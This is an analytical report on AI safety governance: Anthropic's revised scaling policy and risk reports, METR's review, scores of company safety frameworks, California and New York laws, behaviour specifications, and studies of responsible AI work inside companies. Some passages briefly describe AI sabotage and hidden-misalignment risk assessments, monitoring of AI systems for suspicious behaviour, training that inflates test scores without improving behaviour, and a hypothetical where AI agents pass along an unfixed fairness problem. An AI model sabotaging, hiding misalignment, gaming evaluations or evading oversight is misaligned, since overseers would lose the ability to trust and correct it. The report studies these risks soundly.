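The safeguards for this threshold are mostly plans for the company's own conduct. Anthropic says it will log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans to fund ambitious security research, assess its models' alignment systematically, and develop internal testers who are better at defeating its safeguards than outsiders competing for rewards.

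Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met a version of the last goal in October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding weaknesses and compared it with the results of public competitions held between April and September. The goal is fairly precise, with a deadline and a comparison, which is more than many formal standards contain. But Anthropic itself set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result.

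The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve a Risk Report every three to six months and decide whether development may continue. If their case depends heavily on the argument that competitors would create the risk anyway, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve the report.

Anthropic commits to delaying development in only two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. In other circumstances, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

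Earlier versions of the policy listed controls for future models. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid and instead asks what argument a developer should be able to make. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, applies this approach to the risk of sabotage. Its case consists of eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. Claude, the company's own model, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review. An inspector can tick off a list of controls, but checking whether "very unlikely" is justified requires an expert who can assess the evidence, and experts may disagree.

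### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed twice

The research threshold is more numerical but has been almost as hard to apply. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. With the baseline in Anthropic's example, that would be a 76-fold annual gain, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two. Probably no one can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart.

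METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of its current models. In documentation dated one day earlier, it had stated that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. As Zinner explains, the two statements are compatible because the documentation describes a single model, while the filing describes the direction of the company's research.

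There is good reason to act on forecasts, because a trend in benchmark scores becomes clear only after the research that produced it is over. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts. METR reports that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other things, and the filing did not specify which models Anthropic meant or how much acceleration it expected.

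Anthropic had also revised the definition of the threshold in February, April and July 2026. The July revision, which took effect a week before the date that METR examined, excluded cases where overall progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace would not indicate. The explanation is coherent, and the policy's change log records it. But Anthropic had to decide whether it had crossed the threshold and could also change the definition. If an outside body had written the threshold, Anthropic would have had to persuade that body to change it.

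On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, and might extend the delay in January. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Amodei said the decision was proactive and not prompted by any incident.

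Amodei also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Version 3.4 lists neither this wait nor the six-week delay among the safeguards for the threshold, so outsiders could not have predicted either from the policy.

### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), appeared to promise much more. It described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". If the company could not put those measures in place, it would have to stop. Version 3.0 removed this commitment on 24 February 2026.

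The central reason was a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what every leading developer does, so if one stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. The one that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

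Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement of version 3.0 that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It had hoped that a crossed threshold would also persuade governments and competitors to act, but the ambiguous result did not persuade them.

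Some of the later safeguards may also have been impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting models from theft. RAND concluded that its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was not currently achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Williams and Freund also say that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They point out that the commitment had always been weaker than it looked, because a footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any competitor about to pass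 one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0, but came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and later used the footnote. The second option would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. Williams and Freund think it is better for Anthropic to admit that it would not keep the promise, especially since existing safeguards stayed in place and the new Risk Reports cover models that the company uses only internally.

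However, Williams and Freund also identify drawbacks to the change. Releasing a model in defiance of a pause commitment would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention. A company that admits to an unacceptable risk in a report and then justifies proceeding will probably attract less. Other companies may copy the weaker promises without copying the reports. The argument from honesty also doesn't explain why Anthropic made so few unconditional promises in exchange. Williams and Freund suggest promising a minimum number of safety staff, or board approval for models above a certain capability, neither of which depends on what competitors do.

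Other critics were harsher. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The coalition accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026).

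The two sides disagree about how a pause by Anthropic would affect the race. Anthropic assumes that competitors would continue, in which case stopping would achieve little. Some of the safety researchers who have broken with the company argue that it has pushed the industry closer to self-improving AI, in which case stopping would remove some of the pressure on everyone else. The delay announced at the end of November is weak evidence, because six weeks is too short to test how competitors respond. It does suggest that a short pause need not frighten investors, since the company's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened.

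### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria, which are divided into four equally weighted groups. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. One or two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

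One criterion is whether a company expresses the greatest risk it will accept as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It did not state what probability of such harm it would accept, so it scored 10 per cent.

| Area | Highest company score | Median | Score with every company's best practice combined |
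| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

The last column is the most useful because it separates what companies have failed to adopt from what nobody has worked out. A company could reach 75 per cent on governance by copying its competitors, for instance by setting up a risk committee like the one at the Emirati company G42 and a board committee like OpenAI's. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined reach only 39 per cent, which fits the finding of Ziosi and colleagues that the unsolved scientific problems are concentrated in risk analysis.

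No company set a substantial numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them. The formal standards also lack this kind of pass mark. The companies' safeguards against losing control of an AI system were weaker still, with a median score of 6 per cent, and were mostly descriptions of research the companies hoped to do.

Companies that wrote down numbers chose different ones. One OpenAI threshold for self-improving AI required progress at about five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, but version 3.0 refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". If the pace of AI progress doubled, Anthropic would have reached its current threshold, OpenAI would be well short of its fivefold threshold, and nobody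 outside Google DeepMind could tell whether it had reached its own.

Stelling and colleagues followed two revisions during their study, one by Google DeepMind and one by xAI. Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In its later version, xAI dropped the commitment to outside tests and wrote only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Neither company clearly explained these changes. The researchers contrast this with Anthropic, which gave up a more important commitment but published its reasons at length.

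The scores measure published promises, so they may underrate a company that does more than it publishes and overrate one that does less. A company also earns points for having a threshold, even one that is far too high. Other rankings differ. AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of safety practices, gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, whereas Stelling and colleagues give them 20 and 21 per cent. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

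Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is for version 2.2, which is no longer in force. Version 3.4 would probably lose marks for its weaker commitment to pausing, an area where version 2.2 was among the four best. It might gain some for independence. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, but Anthropic now promises that reviewers of its Risk Reports may publish anything except confidential information. That exception can be large, as METR's difficulty in discussing the forecasts illustrates.

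### When the law enforces a company's own rules

California and New York now require such documents by law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. A company that breaches its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule addresses the unexplained revisions at Google DeepMind and xAI, but it doesn't require the justification to be good.

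SB 53 requires developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds, instead of setting the thresholds itself, and the state can then hold them to their description. Just Security argued that a provider's document becomes the standard by default when regulators have nothing else to use, but in California the legislature chose that approach.

The advantage is that a company's promises have legal consequences even though no committee has agreed on what every company should promise. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. For example, xAI might be in violation if it writes that it "will" have outsiders test its safeguards and then does not, but it can hardly breach a clause that says it "may" do so.

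Companies can also separate their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet its statutory obligations. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead because they found it more comprehensive. In version 3.4 of that policy, Anthropic describes it as voluntary and leaves statutory definitions of catastrophic risk to separate documents. If only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, the thresholds and delays in the better-known policy may have no legal force.

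New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it close to California's law. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for a framework from signatories, but specifies more of its required contents.

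### Behaviour specifications

A safety framework is a set of instructions for people, so developers write a separate behaviour specification to describe how a model should act, for example whether it should tell a user that a business plan is hopeless. They use this specification in training and testing. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a Model Spec.

Here one company handles the principles, operational standards and technical research. It writes a principle such as honesty, explains what it requires in particular situations, trains the model to follow it and tests whether the model does. If the company finds that a clause produces bad behaviour, it can rewrite the clause before the next model, whereas a standards committee may wait years for research on a property it wants to regulate. Anthropic also plans to use AI to search its records for training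 data or methods that conflict with its constitution, which is a form of internal audit.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described an early way to train a model on written principles. The model answers a question, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it, and the developers then train the model on the improved answers. In a second stage, an AI system judges which of two answers better fits the principles, and its judgements replace many of the human ratings that developers would otherwise need.

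The model then needs to apply the principle in situations that its training did not cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. The main test put a model into fictional dilemmas and recorded whether it misbehaved. One kind of training used cases similar to the test. Another taught the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas, which differs from the test because the model is helping someone else decide and has no opportunity to misbehave itself. The paper also tested training on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well.

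Training a model to give advice reduced its misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas to about zero, and the documents and stories helped too. Training on cases similar to those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results in separate audits. If a committee publishes a test, a developer could therefore train its model on similar cases and pass without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere. To guard against this, the committee would need to keep some tests secret or choose ones that look quite different from anything in the training data.

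The study's encouraging result has limits, because Anthropic tested only its own older models, and a rate near zero on one set of fictional dilemmas does not establish the rate in ordinary use. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in the update from Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods generalize better than others. Together, the two findings mean that a clause in a constitution is not good evidence of how the model will behave, even when the company has sincerely trained the model to follow it.

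The text of a specification can also be at fault. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated scenarios that force a model to choose between two legitimate principles. They gave the scenarios to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and measured how much the answers differed. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases, and strong divergence was a good predictor of problems in the specifications, including direct contradictions and ambiguous principles.

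Suppose a specification requires a model to respect users' choices and also to protect their wellbeing, and a user asks for help with a dangerously strict diet. One model may provide the plan and another may refuse, and a clause in the specification supports each response. Whittlestone and colleagues found the same difficulty in lists of principles, and it remains in a specification even though the text is far longer and more detailed. A company can use the scenarios to find where its text leaves the choice open, but not to decide which principle should prevail.

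Outsiders can run such tests more easily than any check on a safety framework. Once a company has published its specification and released the model, they can put thousands of difficult cases to the model and compare its answers with the text. By contrast, METR could calculate the factor of 1.97 only because Anthropic had agreed to share its private figures.

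## What happens to a principle inside a company?

Outsiders can compare a released model with its developer's specification, but they cannot attend the meetings where teams decide whether a poor fairness score should delay a launch. Most of what researchers know about these meetings comes from interviews with people who attend them.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of responsible AI work, meaning staff's efforts to make AI products fair, safe, private and accountable. The reviewers included only peer-reviewed research that involved people in industry, and they read every paper without using generative AI.

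### What the research covers

Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Surveys appear in 28 papers and workshops in 26, and some papers used more than one method. Only three papers used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches and questions people as they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. If a data scientist tells an interviewer that her team tests every model for bias, the interviewer has usually not seen the tests or what the team did with the results.

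The participants also come from a few countries. In the review's overview, 130 of the 161 papers include people from the United States, 62 include people from the United Kingdom or elsewhere in Europe, and 9 include people from Asia. A later passage puts the American share at 38.42 per cent, and the review does not explain the discrepancy. This matters because attitudes vary between countries. In a 2023 comparison by Di, American technology workers worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese workers were more likely to see it as a way to narrow income gaps between regions.

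Most of the studies concern predictive systems, such as hiring tools, rather than generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for more research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The reviewers also belong to the field they reviewed, since all nine had published studies that met the review's criteria and five work at Microsoft Research. If more than 120 papers mention a problem, researchers have heard about it very often, but we can't infer from that count what share of companies have it.

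### Four areas of progress and what limits them

Staff have become more aware of AI ethics. Many developers in studies from 2019 to 2022 had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their jobs, whereas participants in later studies usually had. The best evidence comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Most other comparisons are between different groups of participants, so the later groups may simply have included more people interested in ethics.

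Practitioners' knowledge of responsible AI has not kept up with their awareness of it. More than 120 papers report that even staff whose job includes responsible AI often lack the necessary expertise. In 2022, Deng and colleagues described practitioners who tried to remove bias by deleting the data on people's sex. This often fails, because a hiring model may infer sex from other details, such as career breaks. In 2023, Balayn and colleagues reported that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Since common fairness measures conflict, a developer who tries enough of them will often find one that the model passes.

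Responsible AI work has also become more routine. In the early studies, a developer might discover a bias by chance or start an informal check after a conversation at the water cooler. Studies since 2023 more often describe dedicated staff, regular fairness tests and internal audits. Some employees' performance targets include documentation.

But companies still give this work less priority than other AI development, as more than 120 papers mention. Product teams set the timetable and the budget, so the people who test for bias may have time only for a superficial check. Start-ups find this particularly hard. Crockett and colleagues found in 2021 that people in small firms understood why they should check their models for bias, but the pressure to survive left them little time to do it.

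The third improvement is wider use of tools. Before 2022, many participants had never heard of toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn or IBM's AIF360, which calculate fairness measures. Many now use such toolkits and adapt them to their own products. Some companies have also built NIST's voluntary risk framework into their procedures.

However, more than 100 papers describe the available tools and guidelines as too abstract for the work people do. Bughin surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe in 2024. Their organisations struggled to apply guidelines published by large technology companies, mainly because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development. For example, a team choosing training data gets little help from a toolkit that evaluates only the finished model. Only 19 of the 161 papers proposed something designed for a particular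 use, industry or stage of work. Companies therefore face the same shortage of specific guidance in their internal rules that regulators face in formal standards.

Finally, companies consult outsiders more often, including users, doctors and people who label training data, but they tend to do so after a team has settled the main features. Outside experts are expensive, and privacy rules can prevent a developer from showing patient data to the clinicians whose advice it wants. Workers who label data may notice that their instructions are biased, but they often work for a contractor and have no way to tell the developer.

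Supply chains make this harder. The maker of a hiring tool may not know how another company trained the model inside it, and that company cannot see the applicants' data. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each firm can see.

### What executives report

A principle usually starts with senior management, and many senior managers say their policies do not work well. AAA-ICDR's *The AI Governance Gap*, published in May 2026, summarises a survey of 500 senior legal and executive leaders at organisations with annual revenues of at least $100 million. Of these organisations, 87 per cent had formal AI principles or policies, but only 22 per cent of respondents considered them effective in practice. Another 56 per cent reported good structures but inconsistent execution, and 20 per cent saw a significant gap between policy and practice.

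The 22 per cent figure is less precise than it looks because each respondent decided what "effective" meant. A cautious lawyer and an optimistic chief executive could give different answers about the same company. A principle with no test attached has the same weakness. The sponsor also has an interest in the subject. It belongs to the American Arbitration Association, which provides dispute-resolution services, and its summary stresses how many organisations want outside guidance on AI governance.

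Answers to narrower questions are more useful because someone could check them. Only 33 per cent of organisations had a clear process for escalating problems when an AI system went wrong. Governance rules were applied during development and testing by 72 per cent, but by only 37 per cent when deciding whether a system was ready for release and 44 per cent when monitoring it afterwards. A hiring tool that treats last year's applicants fairly can become unfair when a different group applies, and more than half of these organisations might not notice.

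Executives and staff disagree about the importance of resources. When asked what most separates effective governance from ineffective, 68 per cent of the executives named good collaboration among legal, technical and business teams, the most popular answer. Only 6 per cent named adequate resources, the least popular. Yet a lack of staff and time is one of the most common complaints in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed.

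Both could be right. If nearly every company underfunds this work, money will not explain why some do better than others. Collaboration also costs money, since a lawyer who attends design meetings has less time for other cases. But executives set the budgets, so they have a reason to prefer an explanation that does not require spending more.

### Ethics staff who can measure but not decide

Organisational sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation's daily practice is separate from its stated policy. A company under pressure from customers or regulators may publish principles and set up a committee, but leave its main work alone because changing it would be costly. Critics call this "ethics washing" when the company mainly wants to look responsible. Decoupling can also happen without dishonesty, because the people who wrote a policy in a large company may sincerely believe that somebody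 else is applying it.

Rakova and colleagues interviewed practitioners in industry for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021) and described the organisational causes. The main obstacles included decision-making structures in which nobody was accountable and a habit of choosing projects haphazardly in reaction to events. Such a company may investigate bias after a newspaper story and then lose interest.

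*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) describes the employees whose job is to change such habits as "ethics entrepreneurs" who have to win support for each new practice. They do this in companies that organise work around product launches and reward results that are easy to count. Frequent reorganisations also break up the relationships they depend on. As a result, individuals bear the risk of raising ethical concerns. An employee who wants to delay a launch has no procedure to point to, so colleagues may treat her objection as a personal one.

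Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, looked more closely at what such employees achieve. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight American technology companies, or had done so within the previous three years. Some participants had established lasting practices, including required reviews before release and fairness measurements that many teams could reuse, but these practices often failed to change the products.

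Suppose a company adopts fairness as a principle, and its ethics team adds a fairness score to the system that engineers use to compare versions of a product. Every comparison now shows the score next to revenue, so the company has put its principle into practice. But if the product team still releases the less fair version because it earns more, the score has not affected which version is released. One interviewee whose team had added such a score said that "getting it included is one thing", and that getting people to act on it was another.

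Measurement is easier to introduce than correction because it does not interfere with anyone's goals. Correcting a problem may delay a launch or remove a feature. At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines, a scientist who joined a major project was told to do their best in the three months before release, whatever the findings. In another case, ethics staff wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs of a generative AI product. The product team kept the feature because it expected customers to like it, and accepted stricter limits elsewhere as a compromise.

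Several interviewees thought product managers should make the final decision. This is reasonable, since someone has to weigh fairness against cost and usefulness, and a fairness specialist may not be the best judge of all three. But it leaves open when a product manager may overrule the specialist, who must be told, and what reasons are good enough. The company's operational standards could set these rules without giving the ethics team a veto over every product.

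### How the law changes the argument

Ethics staff had the most success when they could cite the law. One told Ahlawat and colleagues that a lawyer's objection would "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". They also gained influence during public scandals and when they could present an ethical problem as a defect that would drive customers away.

Relying on these arguments narrows the work. Some teams moved staff to legal compliance, which left fewer people to work on explainability and users' control over their own experience. Problems that affect a small group are also hard to present as a threat to the product. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the simplest version a company can release.

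Deng and colleagues found that the prospect of regulation often leads companies to write policies, hire specialists and set money aside. If they are right, Europe's decision to postpone its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 has probably weakened the position of some ethics staff, who can no longer warn of an imminent deadline.

A vague law may also encourage decoupling. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that American employers responded to anti-discrimination laws by creating personnel offices and complaint procedures. Courts came to treat these as evidence of compliance, even where treatment of employees had not improved. Waldman later described a similar pattern in privacy law. This history supports Just Security's prediction that companies' own documents will come to define what AI laws require. It also suggests that regulators should ask both whether a company carried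 out a review and what it changed afterward.

### Product managers who look upwards

Engineers and ethics staff often describe product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether to act on an ethical concern, but product managers tend to see themselves differently. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2026), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom. All participants used generative AI at work or were building it into products.

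The interviewees mostly saw their task as applying standards that senior managers had set. At larger companies, some assumed that another team had already dealt with the ethical questions. One said he trusted his colleagues to have approved the tool because so many teams reviewed a product before launch. A decision can go unmade, even when everyone acts in good faith, if engineers leave it to the product manager, the product manager leaves it to senior managers, and senior managers assume that the ethics team has handled it.

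Incentives also discourage managers from raising concerns. One said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". In the survey, 77 per cent named a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like as a challenge. The exact figure is doubtful, because 27 per cent ticked "none" and at least 12 people must therefore have chosen both. But the next most common answer, a lack of resources or tools, was far behind at 46 per cent.

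About 80 per cent reported at least one responsible practice, but the most common ones were relatively easy to adopt. Some 47 per cent had taken steps to protect data privacy, while 25 per cent had audited a generative AI tool. Only 14 per cent had done adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system fail. A manager can keep confidential data out of a chatbot without asking anyone, but an audit needs staff, time and permission.

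Smith and colleagues found that every practice was more common where leaders were committed to responsible AI and where the company had principles and policies. They state in their abstract that such conditions make some practices "up to fourteen times more likely", which overstates the result because the figure is an odds ratio. Odds compare the people who do something with those who don't, so a share of 25 per cent means odds of one to three. The odds ratio for having principles and taking ethics training was 7.06. If 25 per cent of people at companies without principles had taken the training, that ratio would imply about 70 per cent at companies with them, which is less than three times the share.

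The survey also doesn't establish that principles caused the training. A company that cares about the subject might introduce both, or one that already trains its staff might later write down its principles. The answers are self-reported, only about half the respondents described themselves as product managers, and Google funded the research. Still, the results fit the interviews in one important respect. Clear incentives had a statistically significant link with audits and adversarial testing, but not with protecting privacy or documenting data and models. Individual goodwill may be enough for practices that take fewer resources, while the more demanding ones depend more on what the company rewards.

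### Staff who think the rules do not apply

Better guidance does not help if people see no reason to use it. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied a technology organisation whose governance team had written templates, designed training and coached staff in person. In 2023 they observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions and interviewed two governance team members and three data scientists.

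The data scientists mostly ignored the material. One filled in a design template but skipped the sections on fairness and validation because she needed only the part about data sources. Responsible AI came up once in the project meetings, in passing. Another team completed its assessment after the work was over, to show clients that it had complied. One data scientist, asked about possible concerns, immediately said the project had none.

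Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly responsible. Developers have read so much about bias by race or gender that they may assume a system that uses neither is harmless. The researchers illustrate this mistake with an AI-generated story about software that schedules lift repairs according to use. The software gives low priority to an accessible lift that only one employee needs, and he eventually gets trapped. It needs no data about disability to cause this harm. A later experiment with 29 practitioners tested whether vivid stories about their own systems would hold their attention better than ordinary ones.

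The study covered one organisation, which did not allow the researchers to record meetings, so they relied on notes. But they watched people work, which few of the studies in the review by Deng and colleagues did, and they saw behaviour that a survey could easily miss. For example, the team that filled in its assessment afterwards could truthfully have told a surveyor that it used the company's template, and it would have passed an audit that checked only for a completed form.

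The case also complicates the product managers' request for clearer guidance. This organisation had written, step-by-step instructions and people to explain them, but there was no consequence for ignoring the instructions. One developer said she would use the assessment template only if the company required it. A requirement would probably produce more completed forms, but the data scientist who saw no concerns could still answer "none" to every question.

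### Is "gap" the right word?

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, object to calling these problems a "gap", as researchers usually do, because the word suggests that a principle has a settled meaning before anyone applies it, and that practice then falls short. They argue that people work out what a principle requires as they deal with particular data, users and technical problems. Ruster and Davis made a related argument in *The Gaps that Never Were* (2025).

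The evidence comes from 14 interviews, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, with people who design or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking. The participants worked in law enforcement, business, research and survivor support. Nearly all wanted to reduce exploitation, so a conflict between ethics and profit explains less here than in a technology company.

Even so, they understood privacy in very different ways. One participant's organisation had built a chatbot for people who might be victims, on the assumption that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore has no accounts, does not collect IP addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a quick-exit button. An investigator who used data from the dark web and advertising networks also believed in protecting the information they held, but thought that exploitation justified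 using any personal data that might expose it.

Some ethical decisions looked like technical ones. Another team was building a screening tool for workers, and frontline staff wanted it to store photographs to distinguish people with similar names. The developers decided that photographs would put workers at too much risk. Someone who inspected the finished tool would not learn that the team had considered photographs and rejected them. Do-Ngoc and Carmel therefore recommend recording the options that a team rejects and its reasons. A process standard could require such a record with little extra work for the team.

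Their criticism applies to the three-layer picture of AI governance, which can make principles look complete before anyone has used them. In the hiring example, "fair" had no definite meaning until someone chose a measure. The people who make such choices may not share the public's priorities. Jakesch and colleagues compared AI practitioners with a representative sample of Americans in 2022 and found that the public cared more about transparency, accountability and privacy than practitioners did.

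But "gap" is still an accurate word for many of the failures inside companies. The scientist with three months before a launch did not need a better understanding of the company's guidelines. He or she needed the authority to change the product. Do-Ngoc and Carmel themselves identify four points at which an ethical concern can disappear, and at three of them someone has already recognised it. Their four points also help to sort the evidence from technology companies:

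| Point | How the concern disappears | Example | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | Nobody recognises it | A data scientist sees no ethical concerns in a project | Nahar and colleagues |
| Judgement | Another goal counts for more | A product team resists work on local civic content because it would not improve the team's main results | Ahlawat and colleagues |
| Action | Staff lack authority or access | Ethics staff cannot test the live version of a product directly, so they write scripts to collect its output | Ahlawat and colleagues |
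| Design | The product reflects it only partly | A company rushes out a list of blocked terms before a demonstration, and the list breaks other systems | Ahlawat and colleagues |

These failures need different remedies. Training might help a data scientist who does not recognise a harm, but it would not give ethics staff the access they lack. A disagreement about meaning, like the one over privacy, needs a decision. A standard could state which personal data an investigator may combine and for what purpose, but whoever writes it would have to choose between the investigator's view and the chatbot designer's. The interviews cannot settle that choice, partly because Do-Ngoc and Carmel did not interview any survivors or workers whom the systems affect.

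### When the developers are AI agents

Nearly all of this research describes human developers, but AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) reports that the company disclosed the figure in a securities filing. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing each line.

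This could remove some of the barriers that Deng and colleagues describe. If a team has no engineer free to run a fairness test, an AI agent may be able to run it. The agent could also fill in the template that the data scientists ignored, although a well-written form would then be even weaker evidence that a person had thought about the risks. But a faster test does not give an ethics team more say over the launch.

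Dividing work among agents could also leave no one responsible for a problem. Suppose one agent writes a hiring tool, a second tests it and a third prepares it for release. If the second reports a poor fairness score without acting on it, and the third treats the tool as tested and ready, the problem reaches applicants even though nobody decided to accept it. Some product managers already make a similar assumption about their human colleagues.

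A company could try to prevent this by making one agent responsible for safety. Giving a person that responsibility has often not been enough, because product teams could overrule the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed. The person who sets up a team of agents can at least write the responsible agent's authority into the other agents' instructions, but that person may still be a product manager whose promotion depends on shipping.

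## Do codes, checklists, certificates and public promises change conduct?

Companies adopt codes and checklists hoping that people will act differently, but researchers have rarely tested whether they do. Only two of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues were controlled experiments, which compare participants who receive a tool or a rule with participants who do not. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell what a checklist achieved, because the company may also have hired more careful staff or started preparing for a new law in the same year.

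The available experiments suggest that a written rule has little effect on its own. The evidence on certificates, public promises and laws comes from weaker study designs, and some of it shows only what companies chose to publish.

### Two experiments with practitioners

Deng and colleagues do not say which two studies were experiments, but two works in their bibliography seem to fit, and their findings differ. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested how well 119 machine-learning practitioners understood a dataset and a model. Some had interpretability tools, which are meant to make a model easier to understand. Those with the tools spent about a fifth as long on the task as the others and were 17 per cent less accurate.

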